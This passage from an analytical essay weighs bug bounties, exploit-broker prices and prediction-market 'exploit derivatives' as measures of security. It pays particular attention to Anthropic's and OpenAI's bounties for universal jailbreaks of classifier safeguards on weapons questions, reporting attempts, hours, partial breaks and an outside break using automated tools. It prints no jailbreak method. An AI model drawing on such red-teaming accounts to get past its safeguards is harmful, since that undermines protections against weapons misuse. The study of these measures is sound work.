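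The expected cost per exploit is $250,000 ÷ 0.5 = $500,000 for Kestrel and $5,000 ÷ 0.01 = $500,000 for Wren. But Kestrel has a 50 percent chance of being broken within the year, while Wren's chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, if its 300 attempts are independent. The difference comes from the number of attempts, which the price does not include.

Suppose a government badly wants one Kestrel user's messages, and the broker raises its price for a Kestrel exploit to $1 million. Kestrel's code has not changed, so it is no harder to break. Kestrel may even be in more danger, because a second team might decide that looking for an exploit is now worthwhile.

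### What happens when a vendor pays more

Google's reward increase of July 2024, described in the previous section, is the best available test of how the number of reports responds to higher rewards. Wang and colleagues found that Google received reports of about 13 more valid flaws a month across the whole programme, a rise of 37 percent, but their statistical tests gave no clear evidence that the higher rewards had caused it. Reports to two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same did not change significantly.

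Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in pay. Reports of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by 55 percent while the average payment for them rose by 230 percent, an elasticity of 0.24. Exceptional reports rose by 211 percent while the average payment for them rose by 157 percent, an elasticity of 1.34. The second estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 5.39, because it is based on only a few reports a month.

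Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may already have been finding most of the easy flaws at the old rewards. A bounty programme can therefore seem to have few flaws left to find when only the easy ones are running out. Someone who measured weakness by the number of exceptional reports would have wrongly concluded that Google's products became three times weaker in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues did not measure attacks, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Zrahia cites earlier empirical work suggesting that disclosing a flaw can delay the first attack and reduce the total number of attacks. Allodi reviewed some of the same literature and thought it unclear whether disclosure programmes lower the risk.

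### AI and the supply of flaws

All of this evidence predates AI systems that are good at finding flaws. BountyBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in 2025, contained 40 real flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. With up to three attempts at each, the best AI agent found only 12.5 percent of them, worth $3,720 in bounties. When agents received a description of the flaw, the best of them could exploit 67.5 percent.

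Costs have since fallen fast. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which publicly available models looked for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and spent $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, and it chose a flaw it already knew about. Searching a product that may not have such a flaw would cost more, but the tenfold drop from July to September is for finding the same flaw.

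An exploit can sell for far more than it costs to find. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a security company's news digest, describes a $500,000 exploit for the website software WordPress that an AI found using about $25 of computing. If both figures are right, the market price was an upper bound on the cost of breaking WordPress, but it was 20,000 times the computing bill.

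Public disclosures have risen as costs have fallen. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The researchers also recorded more exploited flaws, 141 in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025, but they had seen attacks on only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck put the share at 1.4 percent for the first half of the year, according to The Next Web. The two firms evidently count different things, so a forecaster who used one firm's base rate for a question settled by the other firm's list could be wrong by a factor of six.

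Either share is far smaller than the 85 percent that Allodi found among exploits on sale at RuMarket. The figures cover different periods and use different definitions, and RuMarket's sellers concentrated on very popular software. But the comparison suggests that a flaw's appearance on a criminal market is a much stronger warning of attack than its price. When the price doubled, the chance of attack changed by a dozen percentage points.

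It is less clear whether flaws found by AI are more dangerous than others. Google's researchers found that half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. They thought this largely reflected where people had pointed the AI. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. Counts of AI findings also need careful reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had led to only 126 published CVEs.

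Some bounties have started to fall. The code-hosting site GitHub halved its public rewards from July 27, 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше. GitHub меняет правила игры с 27 июля*. In October, Google stopped accepting product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated and often invalid reports, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Brokers' prices, however, had been rising. AISLE, a company that finds flaws with AI, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that these prices rise despite better tools because the market reprices whatever remains scarce.

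It is uncertain whether brokers' prices will keep rising. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who heads the exploit-industry firm Margin Research, expects the market for "half-days" to swing quickly between glut and shortage, but gives no price data. A half-day is d'Antoine's term for an exploit that the software company doesn't yet know about, in a product under such constant AI scrutiny that a buyer must expect someone else to find the flaw soon.

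An exploit's price can fall because the exploit is expected to stop working sooner, even if the product is becoming safer. Suppose a buyer gains $50,000 for every month that an exploit works. An exploit expected to last 12 months is worth up to $600,000, and one expected to last two months is worth up to $100,000. The price might fall by the same amount if AI had made the product so easy to break that dozens of sellers were offering exploits. An outsider who saw only the price drop could not tell whether the company was repairing flaws faster or attackers were finding them faster.

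## What bounties on AI safeguards have shown

For some bounties on AI safeguards, Anthropic has published estimates of how long people spent looking for universal jailbreaks. These estimates give some idea of the effort behind the attacks, whereas the price of a software exploit does not show how many people are trying to break the product. Anthropic's first two programmes also allow a small test of forecasting, because the first ended with nobody finding a universal jailbreak and the second, in February 2025, was open to the public.

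Few companies pay for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that took a position on jailbreaks, only 27 percent accepted reports of them, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks.

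### Anthropic's prototype test

In August 2024 Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks, with a top reward of $15,000. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The team estimated that 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

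Participants had to find one method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Payment rose with the number of questions answered.

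Over about two months, participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys about working hours. The remaining $92,000 or so was for partial successes, which an outsider would not have known about from hearing only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

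One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because it depended on a software error that let the model continue briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer. That was reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which component failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities, and by that standard the prototype arguably failed once.

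The number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract corresponds to the low end of that interval, but the team warned that self-reports might have inflated all these figures.

### The public challenge

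From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration model protected by newer classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed participants whether each answer passed. There were no cash prizes at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

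Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work in the challenge it ran with HackerOne. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one team had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline case, and the other two had not met its definition of a universal jailbreak. HackerOne put the total payout at $55,000, which was $25,000 more than Anthropic had promised, because Anthropic chose to reward all four teams.

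According to Anthropic's safeguards report, 339 is the number of participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, not the number who tried. The report estimates that each successful participant needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have been the second to end with no successful participants.

### What the first test implied about the second

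Suppose someone had used the prototype test to forecast whether participants would find a universal jailbreak in the public challenge. The simplest model assumes that breaks occur at a constant rate of λ per hour of effort, so the chance of no break in T hours is e^(−λT). At a rate of one break per 1,000 hours, the chance of no break in 3,000 hours is about 5 percent. The absence of breaks in the prototype test therefore rules out only rates higher than this at the usual 95 percent level. At exactly this rate, a further 3,700 hours would produce at least one break about 98 percent of the time.

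To get a single probability, the forecaster has to say how plausible each rate seemed before the test. If all rates seemed equally plausible (a flat prior), then after T hours without a break, the chance of at least one break in the next s hours is s/(T + s). For the public challenge, this is 3,700/6,700, or 55 percent.

A flat prior makes the forecast rather pessimistic, because it puts a lot of weight on very high rates. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which puts more weight on lower rates and gives a chance of 1 − √(T/(T + s)). The table shows both forecasts for three estimates of the time spent on the prototype.

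| Hours without a break | Chance of a break in the next 3,700 hours, flat prior | Same, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 55% | 33% |
| 4,720 | 44% | 25% |
| 7,417 | 33% | 18% |

The clean record did not justify confidence that the next system would survive. Even the most favourable of these forecasts was about a one-in-six chance of a break. If the forecaster had counted the software error as a break, the flat prior with 3,000 hours would have given an 80 percent chance.

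On the log score, where a coin-flip forecast gets 0, the 55 percent forecast scores 0.14 and the 44 percent forecast scores −0.19. Someone who treated the clean record as near-proof of safety and put the chance of a break at 5 percent would have scored −3.32. This is only one comparison, so it can't show the method is well calibrated.

The public demonstration also probably used a different system from the prototype, closer to the improved classifiers in the same paper. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The improved classifiers, which also targeted chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The challenge also had fewer questions and gave participants much more feedback. On the sixth question, successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, whereas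 participants testing the prototype usually got one retry per report. A forecaster who knew all this in advance should have given a higher estimate than the formula did.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Suppose nobody can break a system in less than 33 hours. If 183 people each work on it for 16 hours, their total of about 3,000 hours doesn't test it. If 30 people each work for 100 hours, the total is the same, but they could break the system during about 2,000 of those hours. The prototype's active participants averaged about 16, 26 or 41 hours each, depending on which of the three estimates of the total is right. Some probably worked far longer than the average, but the two lower figures suggest that many stopped before they had a serious chance. A forecaster would learn more from the number of people who had worked for at least 50 hours than from the total hours.

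### Anthropic's later rounds

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entry was by invitation, and the round closed on May 18. Four days later its participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

In the safeguards report from that month, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast limits the share of days on which such jailbreaks are available, so it allows for many short breaks. Anthropic thought it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days. If each fix took five days, jailbreaks available on 10 to 20 percent of days would mean roughly 7 to 15 separate breaks a year. A bettor could therefore have put the chance of at least one public break within the year at 95 percent without contradicting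 the company.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounty results for four successive systems. The first checked requests and answers separately. The second checked each answer together with the request that produced it. The third screened everything with a classifier that needed little compute, then used a stronger one to check whatever looked suspicious. The fourth, the production system, used the model's internal activity for the first screening. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got answers to all eight.

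| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by their finders' own estimates, and the one against the second system took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and its one serious flaw took 30 hours to find.

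Serious flaws per attempt fell by 73 percent from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. If the production system had been as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced no universal jailbreak about 32 percent of the time, and at most one serious flaw about 12 percent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the bounty results alone are not enough to establish it.

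For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. A participant with a method that answered six of the eight questions therefore had less reason to finish and report it. This lower pay could explain some of the fall in serious flaws found. The company also replaced four of the questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, which should have made their work more efficient.

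The two-stage system had the most impressive record, with no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, there was only about a 4 percent chance of that result, so the bounty was fairly strong evidence of progress. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty's participants either could not find one or did not think $35,000 was worth the work. In either case, the unclaimed reward was a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do.

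Fable 5 was a similar case. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial period. A flat prior would have put the chance of a break in the next 1,000 hours at 50 percent, because after testing without a break it always gives even odds of one in a further period of the same length. After launch, a thousand people could put in those hours in an afternoon, although most of them would be less skilled than the bounty's participants.

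Other counts from the same week used looser definitions. 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreaks of many developers' models, tried every technique in its catalogue on Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't define what counts as working, and 0DIN sells testing services. The downward trend is consistent with Anthropic's account of stronger safeguards, but a bet that any jailbreak would work would have won, while a bet on a universal one would have lost.

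### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI began paying for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, when it invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks by itself. The researchers had to defeat a ten-level challenge about biology and chemistry.

The next round covered GPT-5, with testing from September 16. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five.

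On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later models. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no results from the three earlier rounds and didn't say how many people took part, how long they worked, or whether anyone won.

Outside the bounty, the AI Security Institute tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards between May and August 2025, the months before ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 came out. According to OpenAI, the testing led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which resulted in engineering fixes. Skilled testers with close access were evidently finding flaws at that time, but it is unknown whether the bounty's participants were finding them too.

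### Why a doubled reward is not a doubled cost

OpenAI's increase probably does not mean that its models had become twice as hard to break. OpenAI also doubled the reward for GPT-5.5, which had been in the programme at $25,000 since April and is unlikely to have become twice as hard to break on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI did not say why it raised its reward, and a company might do so for many reasons. In its safeguards report, Anthropic said it would consider paying more if it saw evidence that buyers would pay more than its bounty for universal jailbreaks, or if too few testers took part. A company might also pay more because nobody had claimed the old reward, or because someone had claimed it too easily and the company wanted to find other weaknesses.

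Competition for testers could be part of the explanation. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in October 2026 Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. OpenAI also pays more for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI increased its payout for exceptional critical findings in November. That maximum is more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's servers are three times as hard to break into as its biology safeguards.

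In Anthropic's programmes, reward was only loosely connected to difficulty. From the older design to the production system, the top reward rose by about 40 percent, while the rate of serious flaws fell by 73 percent.

Cost is easier to estimate from payments and working hours together. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its top reward, then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a skilled participant who needed 50 hours, but that rate assumes the participant is certain to succeed. The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and $26,000 spread over those hours would have come to about $7 an hour.

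At $100 an hour, the same figures put the cost of breaking the demonstration system between $5,000 for 50 hours of work and $370,000 for 3,700 hours. The $5,000 estimate is too low even for the best-placed attacker, who could not have been sure of success, while $370,000 is roughly what a company would have spent to hire the whole crowd. Schechter's measure is the expected cost for the best-placed attacker, so it should be much closer to $5,000. It is at most $20,000, because Anthropic bought a universal jailbreak at that price. That limit applies only to a demonstration in which a grader checked every answer and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have had no grader, and might have lost access after setting off too many alarms.

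### The argument over entry and secrecy

The terms of these bounties hide most of what a forecaster would want to know. OpenAI accepts only vetted applicants, and its non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who spent 200 hours without success could not tell anyone. OpenAI can also choose to pay smaller awards for partial successes. If someone had answered nine of the ten questions about GPT-5, the company could have paid for the method and fixed the flaw without the public learning that anyone had come close.

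*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such programmes are too narrow. It proposes letting the public submit reports, offering newcomers a qualifying test, and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports. It also suggests that openness about past decisions would reassure researchers that companies pay fairly.

The post illustrates the problem with secrecy using OpenAI's separate public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks because OpenAI leaves those to its private campaigns. When the post appeared, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems were fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules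 strictly to save money. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right without a list of rejected reports.

Anthropic said that it limited its May 2025 round to invited participants so that it could give them timely feedback. It chose the prototype's participants partly for their ethical judgement, which matters when the task is to extract information about weapons. It also edited its public safeguards report to remove details that could help attackers. If an open programme used a grader, a malicious participant could also learn from it which answers were accurate. Anthropic noted that real attackers normally lack such a check and would have to test a model's instructions by following them.

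Some of these problems have partial solutions. The post suggests that language models could grade public submissions, and Anthropic's challenge showed that this can work. Its grader refused to assess about 1 percent of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 percent. A company could also limit an open contest to questions whose answers are not especially dangerous, as Sharma and colleagues did with their ten questions. An open contest would not necessarily attract the best attackers, however. The people who broke the two-stage system had expertise and automated tools, and a larger crowd of hobbyists might have had neither.

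The case for keeping jailbreak methods secret is much stronger than the case for keeping a bounty's overall figures secret. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that 150 people had spent 4,000 hours on a model and that the best of them had got it to answer seven questions out of ten. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for several systems without revealing a usable method. Such figures might embarrass a company whose bounty had attracted little effort, so the company has a reason to withhold them even though they would be useful to everyone else.

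The forecast depends heavily on the missing totals. If OpenAI's $50,000 reward has gone unclaimed through 200 hours of work, the flat prior gives an 83 percent chance of a universal jailbreak in the next 1,000 hours, but if the total is 20,000 hours instead, the chance is about 5 percent.

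## How a bet on a security failure works

A bounty pays nothing for a failed attack, but a tester who finds no flaw could profit by betting that the safeguard will hold. The bet would be a prediction-market contract on whether a named product will suffer a security failure by a named date. Rainer Böhme, a researcher in the economics of security, proposed such contracts for ordinary software in *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin. He called them remote root derivatives, after the term for taking complete control of a machine from a distance, but later writers mostly call them exploit derivatives.

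### The pair of contracts

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes a proposal for paired contracts. One pays a fixed amount if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a specific date, and the other pays if somebody does.

Suppose an exchange issues such a pair for Heron, the imaginary model of the earlier sections. "Broken" pays $1 if an independent judge confirms a universal jailbreak by June 30, and "survives" pays $1 if not. The exchange can sell the pair for $1 at no risk, because exactly one of the two will pay. A buyer who expects Heron to survive can keep "survives" and sell "broken" for, say, 30 cents, for a net cost of 70 cents. The exchange doesn't have to estimate Heron's chances and can issue as many pairs as people want.

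This also keeps the two prices close to $1 in total. If "broken" traded at 35 cents and "survives" at 75, anyone could buy a pair for $1, sell the halves for $1.10, and repeat until the profit disappeared.

Anderson and Moore expected the prices to reflect the consensus on the software's quality, which is slightly too generous. The contract pays when somebody finds a flaw and the judge hears of it, so a badly written program that nobody bothers to attack would look safe. The price of an exploit derivative therefore combines the traders' opinion of the product with their guess at the number of attempts, which the price of an exploit leaves out.

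### Who would buy each side

Some buyers would use the contracts to protect themselves against a loss. Suppose a company called Tern sells a service built on Heron and would lose $50,000 if a jailbreak led to the model's withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5. Tern can buy 50,000 "broken" contracts at 30 cents each, for $15,000. If Heron is broken and withdrawn, the $50,000 payout covers the loss. But if Heron is withdrawn for some other reason, Tern loses both the $50,000 and the $15,000.

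Buyers like Tern can distort the price. People routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so Tern might pay 36 cents for protection against a failure that has a 30 percent chance of happening. If most of the demand came from such companies and few traders were willing to bet against them, the price would overstate the danger.

In *Design and Performance Aspects of Information Security Prediction Markets for Risk Management*, Pandey and Snekkenes list six likely groups of traders: users, insurers, investors, the product's vendor, its competitors and security researchers. They expect vendors to trade to prove that their software is secure, which means buying "survives". Anderson and Moore expected vendors to hedge, which means buying "broken". Heron's developer might want to do either, and if trading were anonymous, no outsider would know which it had done.

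Researchers would trade on what they learned. Mira, a professional tester, spends 100 hours on Heron, finds nothing, and lowers her estimate of the chance of a break from 30 to 20 percent. She can then buy "survives" for 70 cents, which is 10 cents less than she thinks it is worth. The contract also deals with Ozment's problem of false claims to have searched, because Mira risks her own money. Someone who hasn't looked at Heron has no particular reason to expect a profit from the same trade.

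If Mira had found a universal jailbreak instead, she could have bought "broken" at 30 cents, reported the method and collected $1 per contract. In 2011, nealmcb argued on the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange that this gives researchers a reason both to find flaws and to disclose them responsibly, since the contract pays only on disclosure. Another contributor replied that speculators would soon outnumber the people who needed protection, and that some would then want the failures to happen. A trader who helps cause a break receives the same payout per contract as one who only predicts it.

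### Böhme's comparison

In 2006 Böhme compared exploit derivatives with three other markets: bug challenges, which include bounties; vulnerability brokers, which buy flaws and pass the information to subscribers; and cyber-insurance. Rao, Link and colleagues (2019), in *A market for trading software issues*, restate the criteria. Prices should carry information about a product's security, the money should encourage people to deal with flaws, users should be able to hedge, and the market should be efficient, with low transaction costs, transparent trades and accountable traders. Applied to the four markets, the criteria give roughly this picture:

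| Market | Information in the price | Reward for finding flaws | Protection for users | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug challenge | A bound on the cost to break, if enough people search | Direct | None | Simple, but the producer sets the price |
| Broker | Little, if the broker keeps its prices secret | Direct | Early warning, for subscribers only | Low, because trades are private |
| Exploit derivative | The chance of a failure by a date | Indirect, through betting | A fixed payout | High, if enough people trade |
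| Cyber-insurance | An insurer's estimate of a customer's losses | None | Payment for the customer's own loss | Low, because insurers often send experts to assess each client |

Anderson and Moore also point out that a broker selling early warnings could make its service more valuable by leaking flaws that hurt everyone who hasn't subscribed. They thought insurance premiums might become a good measure of security once insurers had enough data, but the insurance market was underdeveloped, partly because a single flaw can hit many customers at once.

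Exploit derivatives do well in this comparison, especially for forecasting, because only they produce a number that people can read directly as a probability. They are much worse at getting flaws fixed. Heron's developer might see the price of "broken" jump from 30 to 70 cents without knowing what somebody had found. A developer that ran a market would still need a bounty, because a bounty report would contain the method.

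### A market with few traders

An ordinary exchange matches each buyer with a seller. If only six people follow Heron closely, Mira may wait for weeks before anyone takes the other side of her trade, and the price may stay at 30 cents long after she has learned something. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for this situation, a formula that always quotes a price for both contracts. A sponsor covers any losses the market maker takes.

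A market scoring rule works as a market maker when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few (Hanson 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*). A simple scoring rule pays one forecaster according to accuracy, so a market with a single trader can still produce a sensible estimate. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) develops the logarithmic version, which became a standard design.

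The formula is easiest to follow in the form that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) credits to Yiling Chen and David Pennock. Let x be the number of yes-shares ("broken") that traders hold and y the number of no-shares ("survives"). The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how much money it takes to move the price. At any moment the price of a yes-share is

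p = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

The price of a no-share is 1 − p. Before anyone has traded, x and y are both zero and each share costs 50 cents.

Suppose b is $1,000 and a trader named Jonas thinks Heron has an 80 percent chance of being broken. He buys yes-shares until the price reaches 80 cents. At that price e^(x/b) is four times e^(y/b), and since y is still zero, x = 1,000 × ln 4, or 1,386 shares. The cost function rises from 1,000 × ln 2 to 1,000 × ln 5, so Jonas pays the difference, 1,000 × ln 2.5 = $916. He pays an average of 66 cents a share, and 80 cents for the last one.

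He gains $470 if the break happens, because his shares pay $1,386, and loses the $916 if it doesn't. At his estimate of 80 percent, he expects to gain 0.8 × 470 − 0.2 × 916, or about $193. If he has the money and doesn't mind the risk, he has reason to keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents, after which each share would cost more than he thinks it is worth.

Jonas's profit depends only on how much he improved the forecast. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) shows that a trader who changes the price earns the new price's logarithmic score minus the old price's. In the log score introduced earlier, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and one of 80 percent scores 0.68 if the event happens and −1.32 if it does not. With b at $1,000, each point of log score is worth $693, so Jonas gains $470 if the event happens and loses $916 if it does not.

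Now suppose Mira believes the chance of a break is 60 percent and buys no-shares until the price of "broken" falls to 60 cents. If Heron survives, she gains 1,000 × ln(0.4/0.2) = $693. Jonas loses $916, so the sponsor keeps the remaining $223. If Heron is broken, Jonas gains $470, Mira loses $288 and the sponsor pays $182. In either case, the sponsor's result depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many trades take place in between.

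That is why the sponsor's loss has a limit. If the market opens at 50 percent, the worst case is that it closes at certainty on the right answer, which costs the sponsor b ln 2, or $693. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the general formula: if an outcome happens, the sponsor loses b times the logarithm of its closing price divided by its opening price. A sponsor who has a base rate can therefore open the market at that rate. If Heron's developer opened at 60 percent, it could lose at most $511 if Heron were broken and $916 if it survived.

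A sponsor who chooses a small b risks less money, but each trade moves the price more. With b at $1,000, an uninformed trader who spends $100 on yes-shares moves the price from 50 to about 55 percent. With b at $100, the same $100 moves it to 82 percent, and the sponsor can lose at most $69.

### What a tester would earn

These formulas also show that a market of this size would pay little for evidence that a safeguard is strong. Mira's 100 hours without a find lowered her estimate from 30 to 20 percent. With b at $1,000 and the price at 30 cents, she would buy about 539 no-shares for $405. She would gain $134 if Heron survived and lose the $405 if it did not. At her own estimate, her expected profit is $26, or 26 cents per hour of work.

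If she had found a universal jailbreak and pushed the price from 30 to 99 percent, she would have made about $1,194, which is 46 times as much. The larger payout is appropriate because a working jailbreak nearly settles the question, while one tester's failure changes the probability by ten points.

The sponsor would have to set b at about $389,000 to pay Mira $100 an hour for finding nothing, and could then lose up to $468,000 if Heron were broken. OpenAI's bounty pays $50,000 and costs nothing in prizes if nobody earns one. An exploit derivative does reward evidence of strength, but the reward would be large enough to prompt much testing only if the sponsor were very generous or many people were willing to bet against Mira. A small market would mostly collect opinions from people who had tested Heron for some other reason.

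### What people tried

Schwalb made an early case for a real market in *Exploit Derivatives & National Security*, which proposed a pilot for trading contracts on flaws in version six of the Internet Protocol, a communications standard that China hoped to deploy across its national network before the 2008 Olympics. Schwalb thought the prices could help predict and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, but that Congress would first have to pass a safe-harbour law to protect the pilot from existing regulation.

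Security specialists were also arguing over the idea. In his blog post *Security Prediction Markets?*, Adam Shostack imagined two bank employees, Alice and Bob, who look at similar password rules. Alice concludes that her bank is very secure, while Bob concludes that his is hopeless. Companies rarely discuss their security failures, so neither can find out who is right, and a market can't extract information that its traders don't have. A commenter named Dan worried instead that somebody always knows the answer already, perhaps an employee who has been tracking an intrusion for eight weeks, and that nobody sensible would bet against that person.

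An automated market maker partly answers Dan's objection, because it will trade with the insider when nobody else will. The sponsor loses money to the insider and gets an accurate price in return. The market maker doesn't help with Shostack's problem, and a subsidy for uninformed traders would be wasted.

A companion post, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Security Prediction Markets: theory & practice* (2008), proposed experimenting instead of debating. Its open questions included whether people could bet on their own employers and whether bets should be anonymous. Around 2011, Alfonso De Gregorio built BeeWise, a play-money market that partially implemented exploit derivatives. It used a vulnerability database to identify the flaws and a standard severity scale to specify what counted.

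In another 2011 attempt, Dan Geer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, worked on a pilot with Greg Shannon, chief scientist of the CERT security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and others. Krebs (2011), in *A Futures Market for Computer Security*, reported that the organisers hoped to attract about 250 invited experts and would publish the group's forecasts. They were still deciding how to reward participants. Consensus Point, a company where Hanson was chief scientist, supplied the software.

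The organisers were considering questions such as whether the volume of spam would rise by 10 percent in a quarter, whether the House of Representatives would pass a bill with "cyber" and "security" in its title, and whether anyone would defeat a widely used encryption algorithm within two years. None of these questions concerned a named product, so the pilot tested whether experts would forecast security events at all, and tested Böhme's idea only indirectly. Geer thought that even a weak response would be informative, since it might reveal that a question was ambiguous, and warned that prediction markets are "vulnerable to stupid questions."

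The pilot does not seem to have become a lasting market. Twelve years later, the organisers of a forecasting tournament put more than three dozen cybersecurity questions to the public. Writing in Lawfare, they still described the approach as relatively unusual.

Pandey and Snekkenes identified 13 requirements for a proper market, from the type of contract to legal permission, but did not run one. They favoured anonymous trading because an employer might retaliate against someone who bet on its failure. They also required precise settlement rules, including which source would be used to determine the outcome and how long a reported flaw would stay secret while the vendor repaired it.

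Pandey and Snekkenes gave the cautionary example of a 2006 contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by the end of July. News organisations reported a launch early that month. But the contract relied on the US Department of Defense for confirmation, and the department did not confirm the event, so the people who had bet on a launch lost. Pandey and Snekkenes expected traders to allow for this sort of risk in their prices, or to stay away if they didn't trust the process enough.

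### Bugmark, where a price is closer to a wage

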